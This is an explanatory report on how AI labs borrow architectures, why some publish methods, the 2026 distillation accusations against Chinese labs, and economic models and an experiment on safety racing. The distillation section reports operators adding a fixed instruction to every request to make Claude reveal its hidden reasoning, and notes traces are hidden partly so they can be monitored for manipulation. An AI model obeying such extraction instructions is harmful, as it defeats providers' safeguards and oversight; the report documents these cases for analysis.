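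DeepSeek, one of the later users of Muon, had trained V3 with AdamW, but its engineers reported in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that they trained most of V4 with Muon, and they credited both Jordan's group and Moonshot. They kept Moonshot's weight decay and rescaling but used ten rounds of approximation in two stages. They left out QK-Clip because V4's new attention design lets them normalize queries and keys directly. The target size of an update differs only slightly, at 0.2 for K2 and 0.18 for V4, according to *MeqMuon* (2026). DeepSeek's switch is probably the best evidence that Muon works, since a rival with no stake in Moonshot's claims used its own scarce computing power on it.

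Zhipu adapted Muon too. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that latent attention trained with Muon scored worse than attention with eight shared sets of keys and values. Zhipu's engineers split the large matrices by attention head and applied Muon to each piece separately, a method they called Muon Split. On HumanEval, a coding test, the shared design scored 38.5, latent attention 33.5, and latent attention with Muon Split 36.7. The team described the result as a match, which is a little overstated because the split slightly lowered the score on a test of school mathematics.

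DeepSeek later did much the same thing. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the lab now applies Muon head by head, and that the advantage of doing so had also been validated in GLM-5 and Kimi K3. The paper doesn't credit either model as the source of the idea, and DeepSeek may not have got it from them. Accounts of QK-Clip's origin also differ. DeepSeek's V4 team attributes it to Moonshot's first Muon paper, while Moonshot presents it as new in the K2 report. Citations show which labs read each other's work, but they are only a rough guide to who had an idea first.

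### Sparse attention in GLM-5

Latent attention shrinks what the model stores for each token, but the model still compares every new token with all the earlier ones. If a text is ten times longer, that makes about a hundred times as many comparisons. DeepSeek's answer, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, is to pick out the earlier tokens that matter and ignore the rest. A small extra network, the indexer, gives each earlier token s a score for the current token t. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) writes the score as:

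I(t, s) = Σⱼ wₜⱼ · ReLU(qₜⱼ · kₛ)

Here qₜⱼ is one of several short queries for the current token, kₛ is a short key for the earlier token, wₜⱼ is a weight, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The layer then runs ordinary attention on only the tokens with the highest scores. DeepSeek's version keeps 2,048, so at 128K tokens the main step handles 1/64 as many tokens as it would without the selection. The total saving is much smaller, probably in part because the indexer still has to score every earlier token. Zhipu's engineers put the saving at 1.5 to 2 times for long texts.

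*Joint Subspace Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Decoding* (2026) notes that sparse attention was the only architectural difference between DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and the model it was built on, and that DeepSeek aligned the two models' training settings. Rival labs could therefore attribute any change in scores to sparse attention.

Zhipu still ran its own trials before it committed. In a model with nine billion parameters, it replaced full attention in half of the layers with methods that need less compute. In one version, every second layer attended only to a sliding window of recent tokens. In another, those layers kept a running summary of fixed size. On RULER, a test of finding and combining facts in long texts, the original model scored 75.3 at 128K tokens, the alternating window 44.9 and the running summary 64.0. Searching for the layers that could best do without full attention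 raised the window version's score to 69.6, and a simplified running summary scored 67.0.

The team tried DeepSeek's method on a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash. When they trained only the indexer, the RULER score at 128K fell from 79.2 to 71.4. After they trained the whole model on another 150 billion tokens, the score recovered to within 0.35 points of the original. The team concluded that sparse attention is "lossless by construction", but this is an overstatement, because a layer that attends to only 2,048 tokens loses information whenever the indexer selects the wrong ones. The team also didn't test the rival methods on the same model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

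Zhipu added sparse attention to the full GLM-5 near the end of training and adapted the model with 20 billion tokens, compared with DeepSeek's 943.7 billion. Most long-text scores held up or rose, but the score on HotpotQA, a test of combining facts, fell from 66.3 to 63.0. Zhipu's engineers also changed the underlying latent attention, making each head larger and cutting the number of heads by a third. They wrote that DeepSeek had chosen its number of heads to suit the H800 and that this choice made less sense on other chips. According to *SparDA* (2026), the next version, GLM-5.1, has 64 heads. K2 also has 64, but Zhipu was concerned about the computation needed to generate each token on its hardware, while Moonshot was concerned about long texts. Similar constraints explain the resemblance at least as well as copying does.

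Zhipu and DeepSeek have both kept changing the sparse-attention design. In Zhipu's GLM-5.2, every four sparse-attention layers share one indexer (*Multi-layer Indexer*, 2026). DeepSeek's V4 compresses each group of neighbouring tokens into a single entry, then selects among the entries. With a context of a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27 percent as much computation per token as V3.2 and 10 percent as much cache.

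### What DeepSeek took from closed labs

DeepSeek, the most admired lab in China, also borrows heavily from others, including companies that sell closed models. Its V4 model uses a modified form of hyper-connections, which researchers at ByteDance developed. In an ordinary network, each layer adds its output to one running vector. Hyper-connections widen this into several parallel vectors and let the network learn how to mix them. DeepSeek's engineers found that training often became unstable when they stacked many such layers. They therefore required the mixing matrix's entries to be non-negative and each of its rows and columns to add up to one. Mixing with such matrices can't amplify the signal, however many layers the signal passes through.

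DeepSeek adapted its method of predicting several tokens ahead from work by researchers at Meta, but it predicts the tokens in sequence rather than in parallel. Zhipu then modified DeepSeek's version for GLM-5. DeepSeek cites OpenAI for a small mechanism in V4 that lets an attention head pay almost no attention to anything. The citation probably refers to gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, which use the same mechanism.

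So a lab can keep its best models closed and still publish some of its ideas, as ByteDance did with hyper-connections.

### Why the labs have no shared base model

This borrowing raises the possibility that Chinese labs could let DeepSeek train the base model and then specialize on top of it. Shao put a version of this idea to Lambert, describing DeepSeek as a base layer whose engineering the other labs quickly adopt, but he was sceptical. He told her that the labs do test DeepSeek's ideas, but some find that a given innovation doesn't improve their own model. A design depends on where a lab's chips are, what data it has and how it plans to deploy the model, all of which differ between labs.

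Each lab still does its own pretraining, and the reports allow a rough estimate of how much computation is duplicated. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so the total is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens.

| Model | Attention | Optimizer | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
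| DeepSeek-V3 | latent | AdamW | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | latent | Muon with QK-Clip | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5 | latent and sparse | Muon Split | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | compressed and sparse | Muon | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

Moonshot started K2 from nearly the same design as DeepSeek's V3, but training it still took about 90% as much computation. Borrowing the design saved Moonshot months of design work and some failed experiments, but very little of the cost of training. DeepSeek put V3's training at 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour, excluding earlier research and trial runs. Sharing a base model would have saved the labs far more than sharing papers does.

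Moonshot could have started K2's training from DeepSeek V3's weights. Its reasons for not doing so were probably partly technical, since K2 has a different number of experts and attention heads. Pride may also have been a reason. Huawei quickly denied building Pangu on Alibaba's weights, whereas labs readily announce that they have used a rival's design. Lambert also found in Interconnects that Chinese companies want to own the technology they depend on, which is why even Meituan, a delivery company, trains its own model.

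The labs share only some of their code. Lambert reports that labs that start from the same open-source code keep their improvements in private copies. But Moonshot released its Muon code, and DeepSeek released a program that speeds up mixture-of-experts layers.

Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek all want to handle long texts efficiently, but their designs seem to have moved further apart in 2026. On its Kimi K3 model card, Moonshot describes its own attention method, Kimi Delta Attention, and a mixture-of-experts design that uses 16 of 896 experts. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) presents a separate design. DeepSeek has replaced the latent attention that other labs copied from it.

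### Imitation among closed American labs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose too little about their flagship models for outsiders to draw a similar family tree. Google has said that its Gemini models are mixtures of experts, but not how many experts they have. The best evidence comes from the open-weight models that some of these companies also release. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model has 128 experts per layer and uses four for each token. Its attention heads share keys and values, and every second layer attends only to a short window of recent tokens. This design, which doesn't use latent attention, was conventional for 2025. OpenAI may have kept its better ideas for GPT-5, which came out the same week, so gpt-oss may not reflect the design of its flagship models.

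Meta's Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, was dense, meaning that it used all of its parameters for every token. Meta switched to a mixture of experts with Llama 4, which it released in April 2025, about four months after DeepSeek-V3, another mixture of experts. The timing alone doesn't show whether DeepSeek influenced Meta, because a model the size of Llama 4 takes many months to plan and train, and mixtures of experts were already common.

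Researchers who change employers also carry knowledge with them. The gpt-oss model card lists Shengjia Zhao as an author, but by the time OpenAI released it he was chief scientist of Meta's new superintelligence lab. Yao Shunyu, who had also worked at OpenAI, went to Tencent. Even researchers who take no documents will remember which experiments failed, which is often what a rival would most like to know. How much this changes the models is unknown. Neither company would have a reason to announce it, and xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI over hired engineers shows the legal risk of doing so.

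Imitation is much easier to see in products. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company published charts showing that scores rose with more training and more thinking time, but kept the training method secret and hid the full reasoning from users. Google had released an experimental reasoning model by December. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 along with a paper on how it trained the model, and xAI and Anthropic released their own reasoning models in February. Coding agents spread similarly. Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025, OpenAI released its Codex command-line tool in April, and Google released Gemini CLI in June.

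Competitors can learn from a product like this that an idea works and roughly what the result should look like, but they still have to work out how to build it or get help from someone who has. Lambert told Shao that OpenAI is unusually good at changing how people think about AI with one blog post and a chart, and that Chinese labs excel at the next step, making a proven idea work well and cheaply. Chinese labs watch American products closely. Moonshot and Zhipu have their own command-line coding tools, and the visitors described in Lingua Sinica met technicians who were using Claude Code to build their models, although the service is blocked in China. A lab can also learn from a rival's product by distillation, which copies the product's behaviour but reveals little about its architecture.

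### Friendly norms or published papers?

None of this shows that friendlier relations change what labs build. Moonshot could have designed K2 from DeepSeek's report even if the two companies had disliked each other, because it didn't need DeepSeek's goodwill to read the report. The borrowing would look the same even if Lambert's anonymous critic is right about tribalism between Chinese labs. Labs with no particular ties also borrow from one another. DeepSeek used ideas from Meta and OpenAI, and the American company Arcee cites Muon and two Moonshot papers in its *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), though a citation doesn't prove that Arcee used them.

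There is better evidence that publication speeds up the spread of designs. Lambert wrote in November 2025 that some Chinese labs had begun training large models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many companies needed just six months to come close to the best open models (quoted in Willison, 2025). They probably couldn't have done that without detailed reports and downloadable weights to learn from. Zhipu released GLM-5 about five months after DeepSeek first released a model with sparse attention. DeepSeek had already published how the method worked, so most of Zhipu's trials tested whether it suited Zhipu's own models.

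Secrecy doesn't always slow rivals down much, however. Google took about three months to release a rival to o1, less time than Zhipu needed to adopt sparse attention. The cases aren't fully comparable, because Google may already have been working on reasoning models, and similar products can work differently inside. But they suggest that a strong lab can compete without a rival's paper to work from. Publication probably matters more to a newcomer like Meituan, which has fewer people who have done the work before.

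Evidence that norms affect architecture directly would be something like two rival labs dividing experiments between them, or a lab choosing a design so that its peers could use it. The technical reports contain no clear case of either. The closest is DeepSeek's release of V3.2-Exp with a single architectural change, which helped others judge sparse attention, but a careful lab would want the same comparison for itself. Even this kind of evidence is missing for the American labs. Outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether Anthropic uses latent attention in Claude, or whether respect for DeepSeek played any part if it does.

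## Why do some labs publish their methods and others keep them secret?

A lab that publishes its methods helps its competitors, so it needs something in return. Two studies of much older industries suggest what that might be.

In *Collective Invention* (1983), the economic historian Robert Allen studied ironmakers in Cleveland, a district in the north-east of England. Between the 1850s and the 1870s, their blast furnaces grew from about 50 feet tall to 80, and the temperature of the air blown into them rose from about 600 degrees Fahrenheit to 1,400. Both changes saved fuel. A firm that needed a new furnace would build it slightly taller than the last one and tell its neighbours and the engineering societies how well it worked. Another firm would then build a taller one. Allen called this collective invention. Firms shared their results partly because secrets were hard to keep in the district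 and engineers wanted a professional reputation. Some owners also held local ore deposits, which gained value as ironmaking improved.

Eric von Hippel, an economist at MIT, described a more private form of sharing, called know-how trading, in *Cooperation between Rivals* (1987). He interviewed staff at American steel minimills, small plants that melt scrap. An engineer with a problem would phone an acquaintance at a competing mill, who usually helped if the information wasn't vital and expected a favour later. The dinners where White met researchers from four Chinese labs would be an obvious place for such trading.

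In von Hippel's model of such trades, two firms each have one piece of know-how. Each piece is worth v to any firm that has it, plus an extra e to a firm that is the only one to have it. If both firms keep their know-how secret, each gets v + e. If they trade, each gets 2v, so trading is better when v is larger than e. With v = 10 and e = 4, each firm gets 20 if they trade and 14 if both keep secrets. A firm that takes the other's know-how and gives nothing in return gets 24, but it can probably do that only once.

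### When publishing pays

Publishing methods is riskier than trading them, because companies that give nothing back can read the paper too. Discoveries also cost AI labs more than they cost the ironmakers, who learned about furnaces while building ones they needed anyway. A lab may spend millions of dollars on experiments just to find out which design works.

Both studies imply a rule for publishing: a lab should share when the knowledge, users and recruits it gains are worth more than the lead it gives up. This can be written as:

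K + U + H > s × Y

K is the value of improvements outsiders contribute back, U is the value of new users, and H is the value of easier hiring. Y is the lab's yearly revenue, and s is the share of that revenue it would lose to competitors using its work. The two labs below are invented.

| | Small lab | Large lab |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $50 million | $20 billion |
| Gains from publishing | $40 million | $400 million |
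| Share of revenue lost | 30% | 5% |
| Revenue lost | $15 million | $1 billion |
| Net result | gain of $25 million | loss of $600 million |

The small lab should publish and the large one should not, even though the large lab would gain ten times as much from publishing and lose a far smaller share of its revenue. Publishing would make sense for the large lab only if it expected to lose less than 2 percent of its revenue. Under the same rule, a lab would become more secretive as its sales grow.

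A lab can decide separately whether to publish each piece of its work. Published weights let any company with enough chips sell the same model, while a paper on attention helps only those who can train a model themselves. Releasing an old or weak model gives away little, which may be why OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss but not those of GPT-5.

### What Liang told DeepSeek's investors

The most detailed account of one lab's reasoning is a transcript of a meeting that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, held with investors in May 2026. The transcript leaked in July, and DeepSeek has not confirmed that it is authentic (Feng, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, 2026).

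The transcript is probably a fair guide to what Liang argued, but a poor guide to his exact words. According to 姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, software transcribed the recording without distinguishing the speakers, and the audio is not publicly available. In the English version published by Wu (2026), in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, one sentence describes *not* open-sourcing as a concession, which contradicts everything else Liang says on the subject. But a Chinese newspaper reported that a DeepSeek investor vouched for the contents. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round, which suggests the transcript is not a forgery.

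Liang said he saw no necessary benefit in keeping models closed, and asked what ByteDance had gained by it. He didn't worry about other companies deploying DeepSeek's models, because running them cheaply is very hard even for someone who has the weights. He was willing to help Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot do better, since DeepSeek's work was already public. He also said DeepSeek doesn't keep a better version for itself.

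DeepSeek's licence lets companies run its models on their own machines for free. The lab earns money when customers pay to use the models on DeepSeek's machines instead. In February 2025 DeepSeek calculated that a day of this traffic could theoretically bring in $562,027, against computing costs of about $87,000. It assumed that every token was charged at the full price of its R1 model, and its actual revenue was much lower. By May 2026 Liang was talking hypothetically about hundreds of millions of dollars a year from business customers.

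Liang told the investors that open source had no effect on the business, but according to the summary in ifeng's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), he also called it a way of giving up profit. The two claims are hard to reconcile. He believed that DeepSeek could double its prices and lose hardly any usage, but another company with enough chips could then download the same weights and undercut it. Open weights therefore limit what DeepSeek can charge, even if they cost it little at today's low prices. Liang had a reason to play this down, because he wanted money from the people he was speaking to.

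Hiring and keeping staff may matter more to Liang than users do. He said that publishing gives employees a sense of achievement and holds the team together, and that a stable team was the one thing he couldn't compromise on. In an earlier interview quoted by Fortune (2025), he said that a lab loses little by publishing, that technologists find it rewarding when others follow their work, and that openness attracts talent. He also called openness cultural, "not just commercial". The H in the rule could be large for a lab that loses researchers to richer companies.

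He also described openness as a "sweet point" for a company of DeepSeek's size. Small startups may lack the resources for frontier research, and he thought big companies had the resources but found it organisationally hard. This roughly fits the rule, but it doesn't settle what DeepSeek will do when it is bigger. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports only that DeepSeek is "likely" to keep its most advanced models open. According to the translation in The Low Down, Liang told the investors that, in the worst case, selling access to the models could support a listed company. If DeepSeek had to rely on those sales, it would have much more to lose from publishing.

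### Other labs, and a few awkward cases

Moonshot kept its early Kimi models closed and began to publish weights in 2025. Lambert told Shao that Chinese labs can't sign many contracts with American businesses, so open weights are their only practical way to influence the most valuable market. He said Moonshot gained credibility when the American coding tool Cursor adopted a Kimi model, even if Moonshot wasn't paid. In a personal blog post in July 2025, Justin Wong, who worked on Kimi K2, gave reputation as his first reason for releasing the weights. He doubted that K2 would have attracted as much attention if it had been a closed service.

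Alibaba has another reason to publish. It rents out computers, and a popular open model brings in customers who need machines to run it. Its decision to close Qwen4-Max fits the rule if the model itself had become valuable enough to sell, but Alibaba's reasons are unknown.

ByteDance fits the rule well. Doubao already has a huge audience in China, so the company doesn't need open weights to get noticed. It still publishes some research, and in 2025 it released a modest open-weight model. Liang asked what ByteDance gains from secrecy. The fairly obvious answer is that nobody else can offer Doubao.

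In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that publishing Llama wouldn't hurt Meta's revenue because the company didn't make its money by selling access to models. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Meta still earned almost all its revenue from advertising, so his earlier argument doesn't clearly explain the change. Lambert thinks Meta could publish its best models and would benefit if they became a cheap commodity, but that the legal work and distraction aren't worth it. Or Meta may have begun spending so much on researchers that it no longer wanted to share their results with competitors.

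OpenAI and Anthropic have the most revenue to protect. Lambert says they keep their models closed simply because they make more money that way. Both companies also cite safety, since a company can't withdraw weights once people have downloaded them, and users can strip out the safeguards. When OpenAI withheld the architecture and training details of GPT-4 in 2023, it cited both competition and safety.

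Anthropic's early history is a problem for the simplest version of the rule. The company had no revenue and little reputation when it started in 2021, so publishing weights should have been attractive, but it never published them. Perhaps it was protecting revenue it expected to earn later, or perhaps its stated safety concerns were the reason. The rule fits either explanation if expected revenue counts towards Y and the harm from misuse counts as a reason not to publish. But outsiders can't measure most of these quantities, and a rule this flexible could explain almost any decision after the fact. Its prediction about growth is easier to test. If DeepSeek earned billions of dollars from its models and still published the best one, that would be strong evidence against the rule.

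### Ideology, culture and national policy

Lambert saw nothing especially ideological in the Chinese labs' openness. He told Shao that people find it easy to talk about principles when they are publishing anyway, and cited Zuckerberg as someone who did so and then stopped. Alibaba's change of mind within a few months also looks more like a business decision than a change in principles.

Liang may be an exception. ChinaTalk considers his convictions sincere, partly because he has put so much of his own money into DeepSeek. His wealth also makes idealism easier for him than for a founder who has to satisfy outside investors. But openness has mostly served DeepSeek's interests so far, so his sincerity hasn't been seriously tested.

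Lambert suggested that American labs are culturally more inclined to believe they are special and must move fast and stay closed. National culture can't fully explain why some labs are closed, because ByteDance is Chinese and closed, while Lambert's own institute is American and publishes its data, code and weights. A company's openness can also change over time. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, in 2017, but Google now shares far less.

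National policy is a more serious rival explanation. In *China's AI Policies*, Jernite, Chen and colleagues counted the organisations that had published an original model with at least 250 billion parameters on the Hugging Face site since the start of 2025. Fifteen were Chinese, four American and eight from elsewhere. They argue that Beijing encourages cooperation among many competing companies and treats open models as infrastructure, whereas American policy works mainly through a few dominant companies. Some of the researchers work for Hugging Face, which depends on open models, but their count is easy to check.

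The count doesn't show whether policy or commerce led the labs to publish. A crowded market gives each company more reason to seek attention by publishing, whatever the government wants. Liang told investors that China had far too many companies building models and would end up with three or four real competitors. If he's right, and Chinese labs close their models as competitors drop out, competition was probably the main reason for their openness. If the survivors stay open despite large revenues, policy or a belief in openness becomes a better explanation. China may limit model exports, which would complicate this test.

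Policy probably influences a lab's choice by changing how much it gains from publishing its methods or keeping them secret. Official approval makes openness more attractive to a Chinese lab, and American distrust of Chinese companies makes it harder for the lab to sell a closed service abroad. But Beijing's encouragement was evidently not enough to make ByteDance publish Doubao.

### How secrecy changes the technical work

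In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic faced a six-month embargo, and researchers needed approval from several colleagues. The newspaper relied on current and former staff, most of them anonymous, so its report is better evidence that some researchers felt blocked than of how many papers the company held back.

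Such limits can change research direction without anyone ordering it. A researcher who needs publications to build a career has a reason to choose topics the embargo doesn't cover, or to leave. Secrecy may also lead several labs to run the same failed experiment. Nobody has measured this waste. Zhipu avoided some of it by starting from DeepSeek's published work on sparse attention.

Closed labs also hide the full text of their models' reasoning, known as the trace. With o1, OpenAI showed users only a summary written by a model. OpenAI said it did this partly for competitive advantage and partly so that it could read the traces for signs of manipulation without having to train the model to make them presentable. Anthropic and Google showed fuller reasoning for a while and switched to summaries in May 2025. Some developers who used Google's Gemini complained that they could no longer work out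 why it made mistakes.

Reasoning traces are valuable to competitors because they can be used for distillation, in which a student model learns to predict a teacher model's text one token at a time. Suppose a teacher needs 4,000 tokens of reasoning to reach a 200-token answer. A competitor that gets only the answer can train on 200 tokens, which contain the result and perhaps a short explanation. One that also gets the trace can train on 4,200 tokens, including the intermediate steps and corrected mistakes. These numbers are invented, but reasoning traces are often much longer than answers.

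Contracts are another barrier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models, but DeepSeek's licence for R1 explicitly allows distillation, which means training another model on R1's outputs. A university or small company that wants to train on examples written by another model therefore has a legal reason to choose an open Chinese model, even if a closed American one is better.

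### The distillation dispute

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in early 2025, after R1 became famous. Anthropic made a more detailed accusation on 23 February 2026. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had run more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on use in China. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) gives the figures for each lab:

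- **DeepSeek:** more than 150,000 exchanges, aimed at reasoning and grading tasks, and at finding answers to politically sensitive questions that would get past censors.
- **Moonshot:** more than 3.4 million, aimed at coding, tool use and computer vision.
- **MiniMax:** more than 13 million, aimed at coding and tool use.

Anthropic said it traced the campaigns through internet addresses and other technical data, but outsiders can't check this because only Anthropic has the full logs. It also had an interest in the outcome, since it has long supported export restrictions to slow China's AI progress, as Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) pointed out.

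Several people objected that the numbers were too small to explain much. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. Jernite and colleagues wrote that American companies were attributing Chinese success to distillation even though the companies' own figures showed minimal access. Lambert told Shao that the evidence didn't amount to mass theft. He also wanted to know how much of the traffic came from breaking into hidden reasoning and how much from paying customers who used Claude normally while building a competitor. He had little sympathy for Anthropic over the paying customers.

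DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would add little to pretraining. If they averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would come to 300 million tokens, or about 0.002 percent of the text used to pretrain V3. But distilled data is more useful in fine-tuning, which takes far fewer examples. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, so 150,000 good ones would be a substantial addition.

In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about attempts to copy their models, as City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* reported, citing Bloomberg. They do this through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the three founded with Microsoft in 2023. Von Hippel's model explains why fierce competitors would cooperate here. Knowing which accounts are fraudulent is useful to every lab (v is large), but being the only lab to know brings little extra benefit (e is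 small). The companies can also trade this information without revealing how they build their models.

The sharing did not stop the copying. In September, Anthropic published a new report that named seven Chinese labs and gave much larger numbers than its February report, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, more than 23 million to Moonshot over the same months, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. DeepSeek's daily average was more than five times its total in the February report. Better detection may account for part of the increase, but the argument that DeepSeek barely used Claude no longer holds if Anthropic's count is even roughly right.

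Alibaba's operators allegedly added a fixed instruction to every request to make Claude reveal its reasoning, then used the results to fine-tune Qwen. Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their users' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot's users saw Claude's answers and believed they came from Kimi. If this is true, Chinese users' questions went to an American company without their knowledge. Caixin put this claim in the headline of its report, *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), which also said that China's commerce ministry had rejected official American accusations of industrial-scale distillation as having no basis in fact or law.

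One of Anthropic's September allegations is that Alibaba also used Claude to research model architecture and develop its training infrastructure. Even if a lab keeps its own designs secret, the model it sells can help a competitor invent new ones.

Three American security agencies supported the accusations that month. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. That seems too strong, because the agencies estimate that six companies extracted billions of tokens, while each of the leading Chinese labs pretrains its models on trillions. The companies also do a lot of architecture research, which copied text could not replace. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* mentions experts who doubt that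 distillation alone explains the speed of Chinese progress.

The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after the original R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot even includes one of the gpt-oss models, which OpenAI gives away. Distillation probably helped Chinese labs catch up in reasoning and coding and saved them money, but it can't account for most of what they built.

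The defences can harm ordinary customers. In March 2026 Anthropic quietly introduced a mechanism that looked for signs such as Chinese time zones and proxy services, and withdrew it after a researcher discovered it, according to Xataka. The American agencies now recommend that labs subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and might never find out why. Lambert worries most that a government crackdown would cover all distillation, including the kind that academics and small companies rely on for their own models.

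## Does competition make labs do less safety work?

Competition probably makes labs do less safety work, but nobody has measured how much less. Economists have modelled how this could happen, and researchers have tested part of the reasoning in experiments with paid volunteers. The evidence from the labs consists of a few policy clauses, press reports and remarks to visitors.

### The race argument

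Safety work includes testing a model for dangerous abilities, building safeguards against misuse, and studying whether the model does what its developers intend. The argument that rivalry reduces it has four steps:

1. The first lab to reach a new level of capability wins customers, money and talent that later labs don't get.
2. Safety work takes staff, chips and time, so a careful lab arrives later.
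3. If a model causes serious harm, much of the cost falls on other labs and the public, and a lab has little reason to count that part.
4. Each lab therefore does less safety work than it would choose if it could hold its rivals to the same standard.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early mathematical model of how competition affects safety in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins the race. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

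Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ / (e × n)

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race to build AI in which teams can improve their chances of winning by skimping on safety, and the winner's safety level determines the risk of disaster. In one version, no team knows its own capability or its rivals', and capability and skimping on safety count equally towards winning. If there are two teams and each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, both choose half the maximum level of safety, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams it is 80 percent. If there are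 two teams and each is only half as hostile to the other's victory, both choose full safety and the risk in the model falls to zero.

In the model, enmity means how much a team loses when a rival succeeds, which is different from dislike. A researcher can admire DeepSeek and still work for a startup that would go under if DeepSeek won. So even if Chinese labs do get on better than American ones, the model doesn't necessarily imply that they should be more careful.

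Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. For the two fully hostile teams, this knowledge raises the risk from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a close rival has a strong reason to cut corners on safety.

Later models changed several of these assumptions. *To regulate or not* (The Anh Han and three colleagues, 2019) replaced the single choice with many rounds of development. In this model, developers who skip precautions move faster and save money, but their risk of a setback grows each time. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gave firms limited resources to divide between speed and safety. Splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching the goal to leave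 them worse off.

### An experiment with two developers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had participants play an AI race game in which each ran a company competing with another participant's. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished.

In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which advanced them 1 step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5. If both chose the safe move, each earned 1 point, and if both chose the unsafe move, each earned 2. If only one chose the unsafe move, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, for an expected length of nine rounds. When it ended, the player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

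Only the winner risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

An unsafe move always earns 1.4 points more than a safe one, since 2.4 − 1 and 2 − 0.6 both equal 1.4. Over nine rounds, playing unsafe instead of safe gains a player 12.6 points and 4.5 steps. The steps matter more because they decide who gets the 100 points. The table shows a player's expected total earnings if both players make the same move in every round.

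| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, unsafe play is better whatever the rival does. At 60 percent, safe play is better against a safe rival (59 versus 48.6), but unsafe play is better against an unsafe one (27.2 versus 5.4). Safe play becomes the best reply to a safe rival once the maximum risk passes 51.5 percent, where 121.6 × (1 − risk) falls below 59. It becomes the best reply to an unsafe rival only above 92.1 percent. Between those two thresholds, a player who expects its rival to be unsafe will therefore take risks it would avoid if it expected the rival to be safe.

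However, a player who always plays safe can be exploited. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, a rival who makes one unsafe move at the start and then plays safe wins by half a step. That rival has only a 6.7 percent chance of a setback and can expect about 103 points. A cautious player does better by starting safe and then copying the rival's last move.

### What the players did

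Participants chose the unsafe move about 56 percent of the time at both 60 and 90 percent maximum risk, and 64 percent of the time in a group added later with a maximum risk of 10 percent. The researchers had predicted in advance that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

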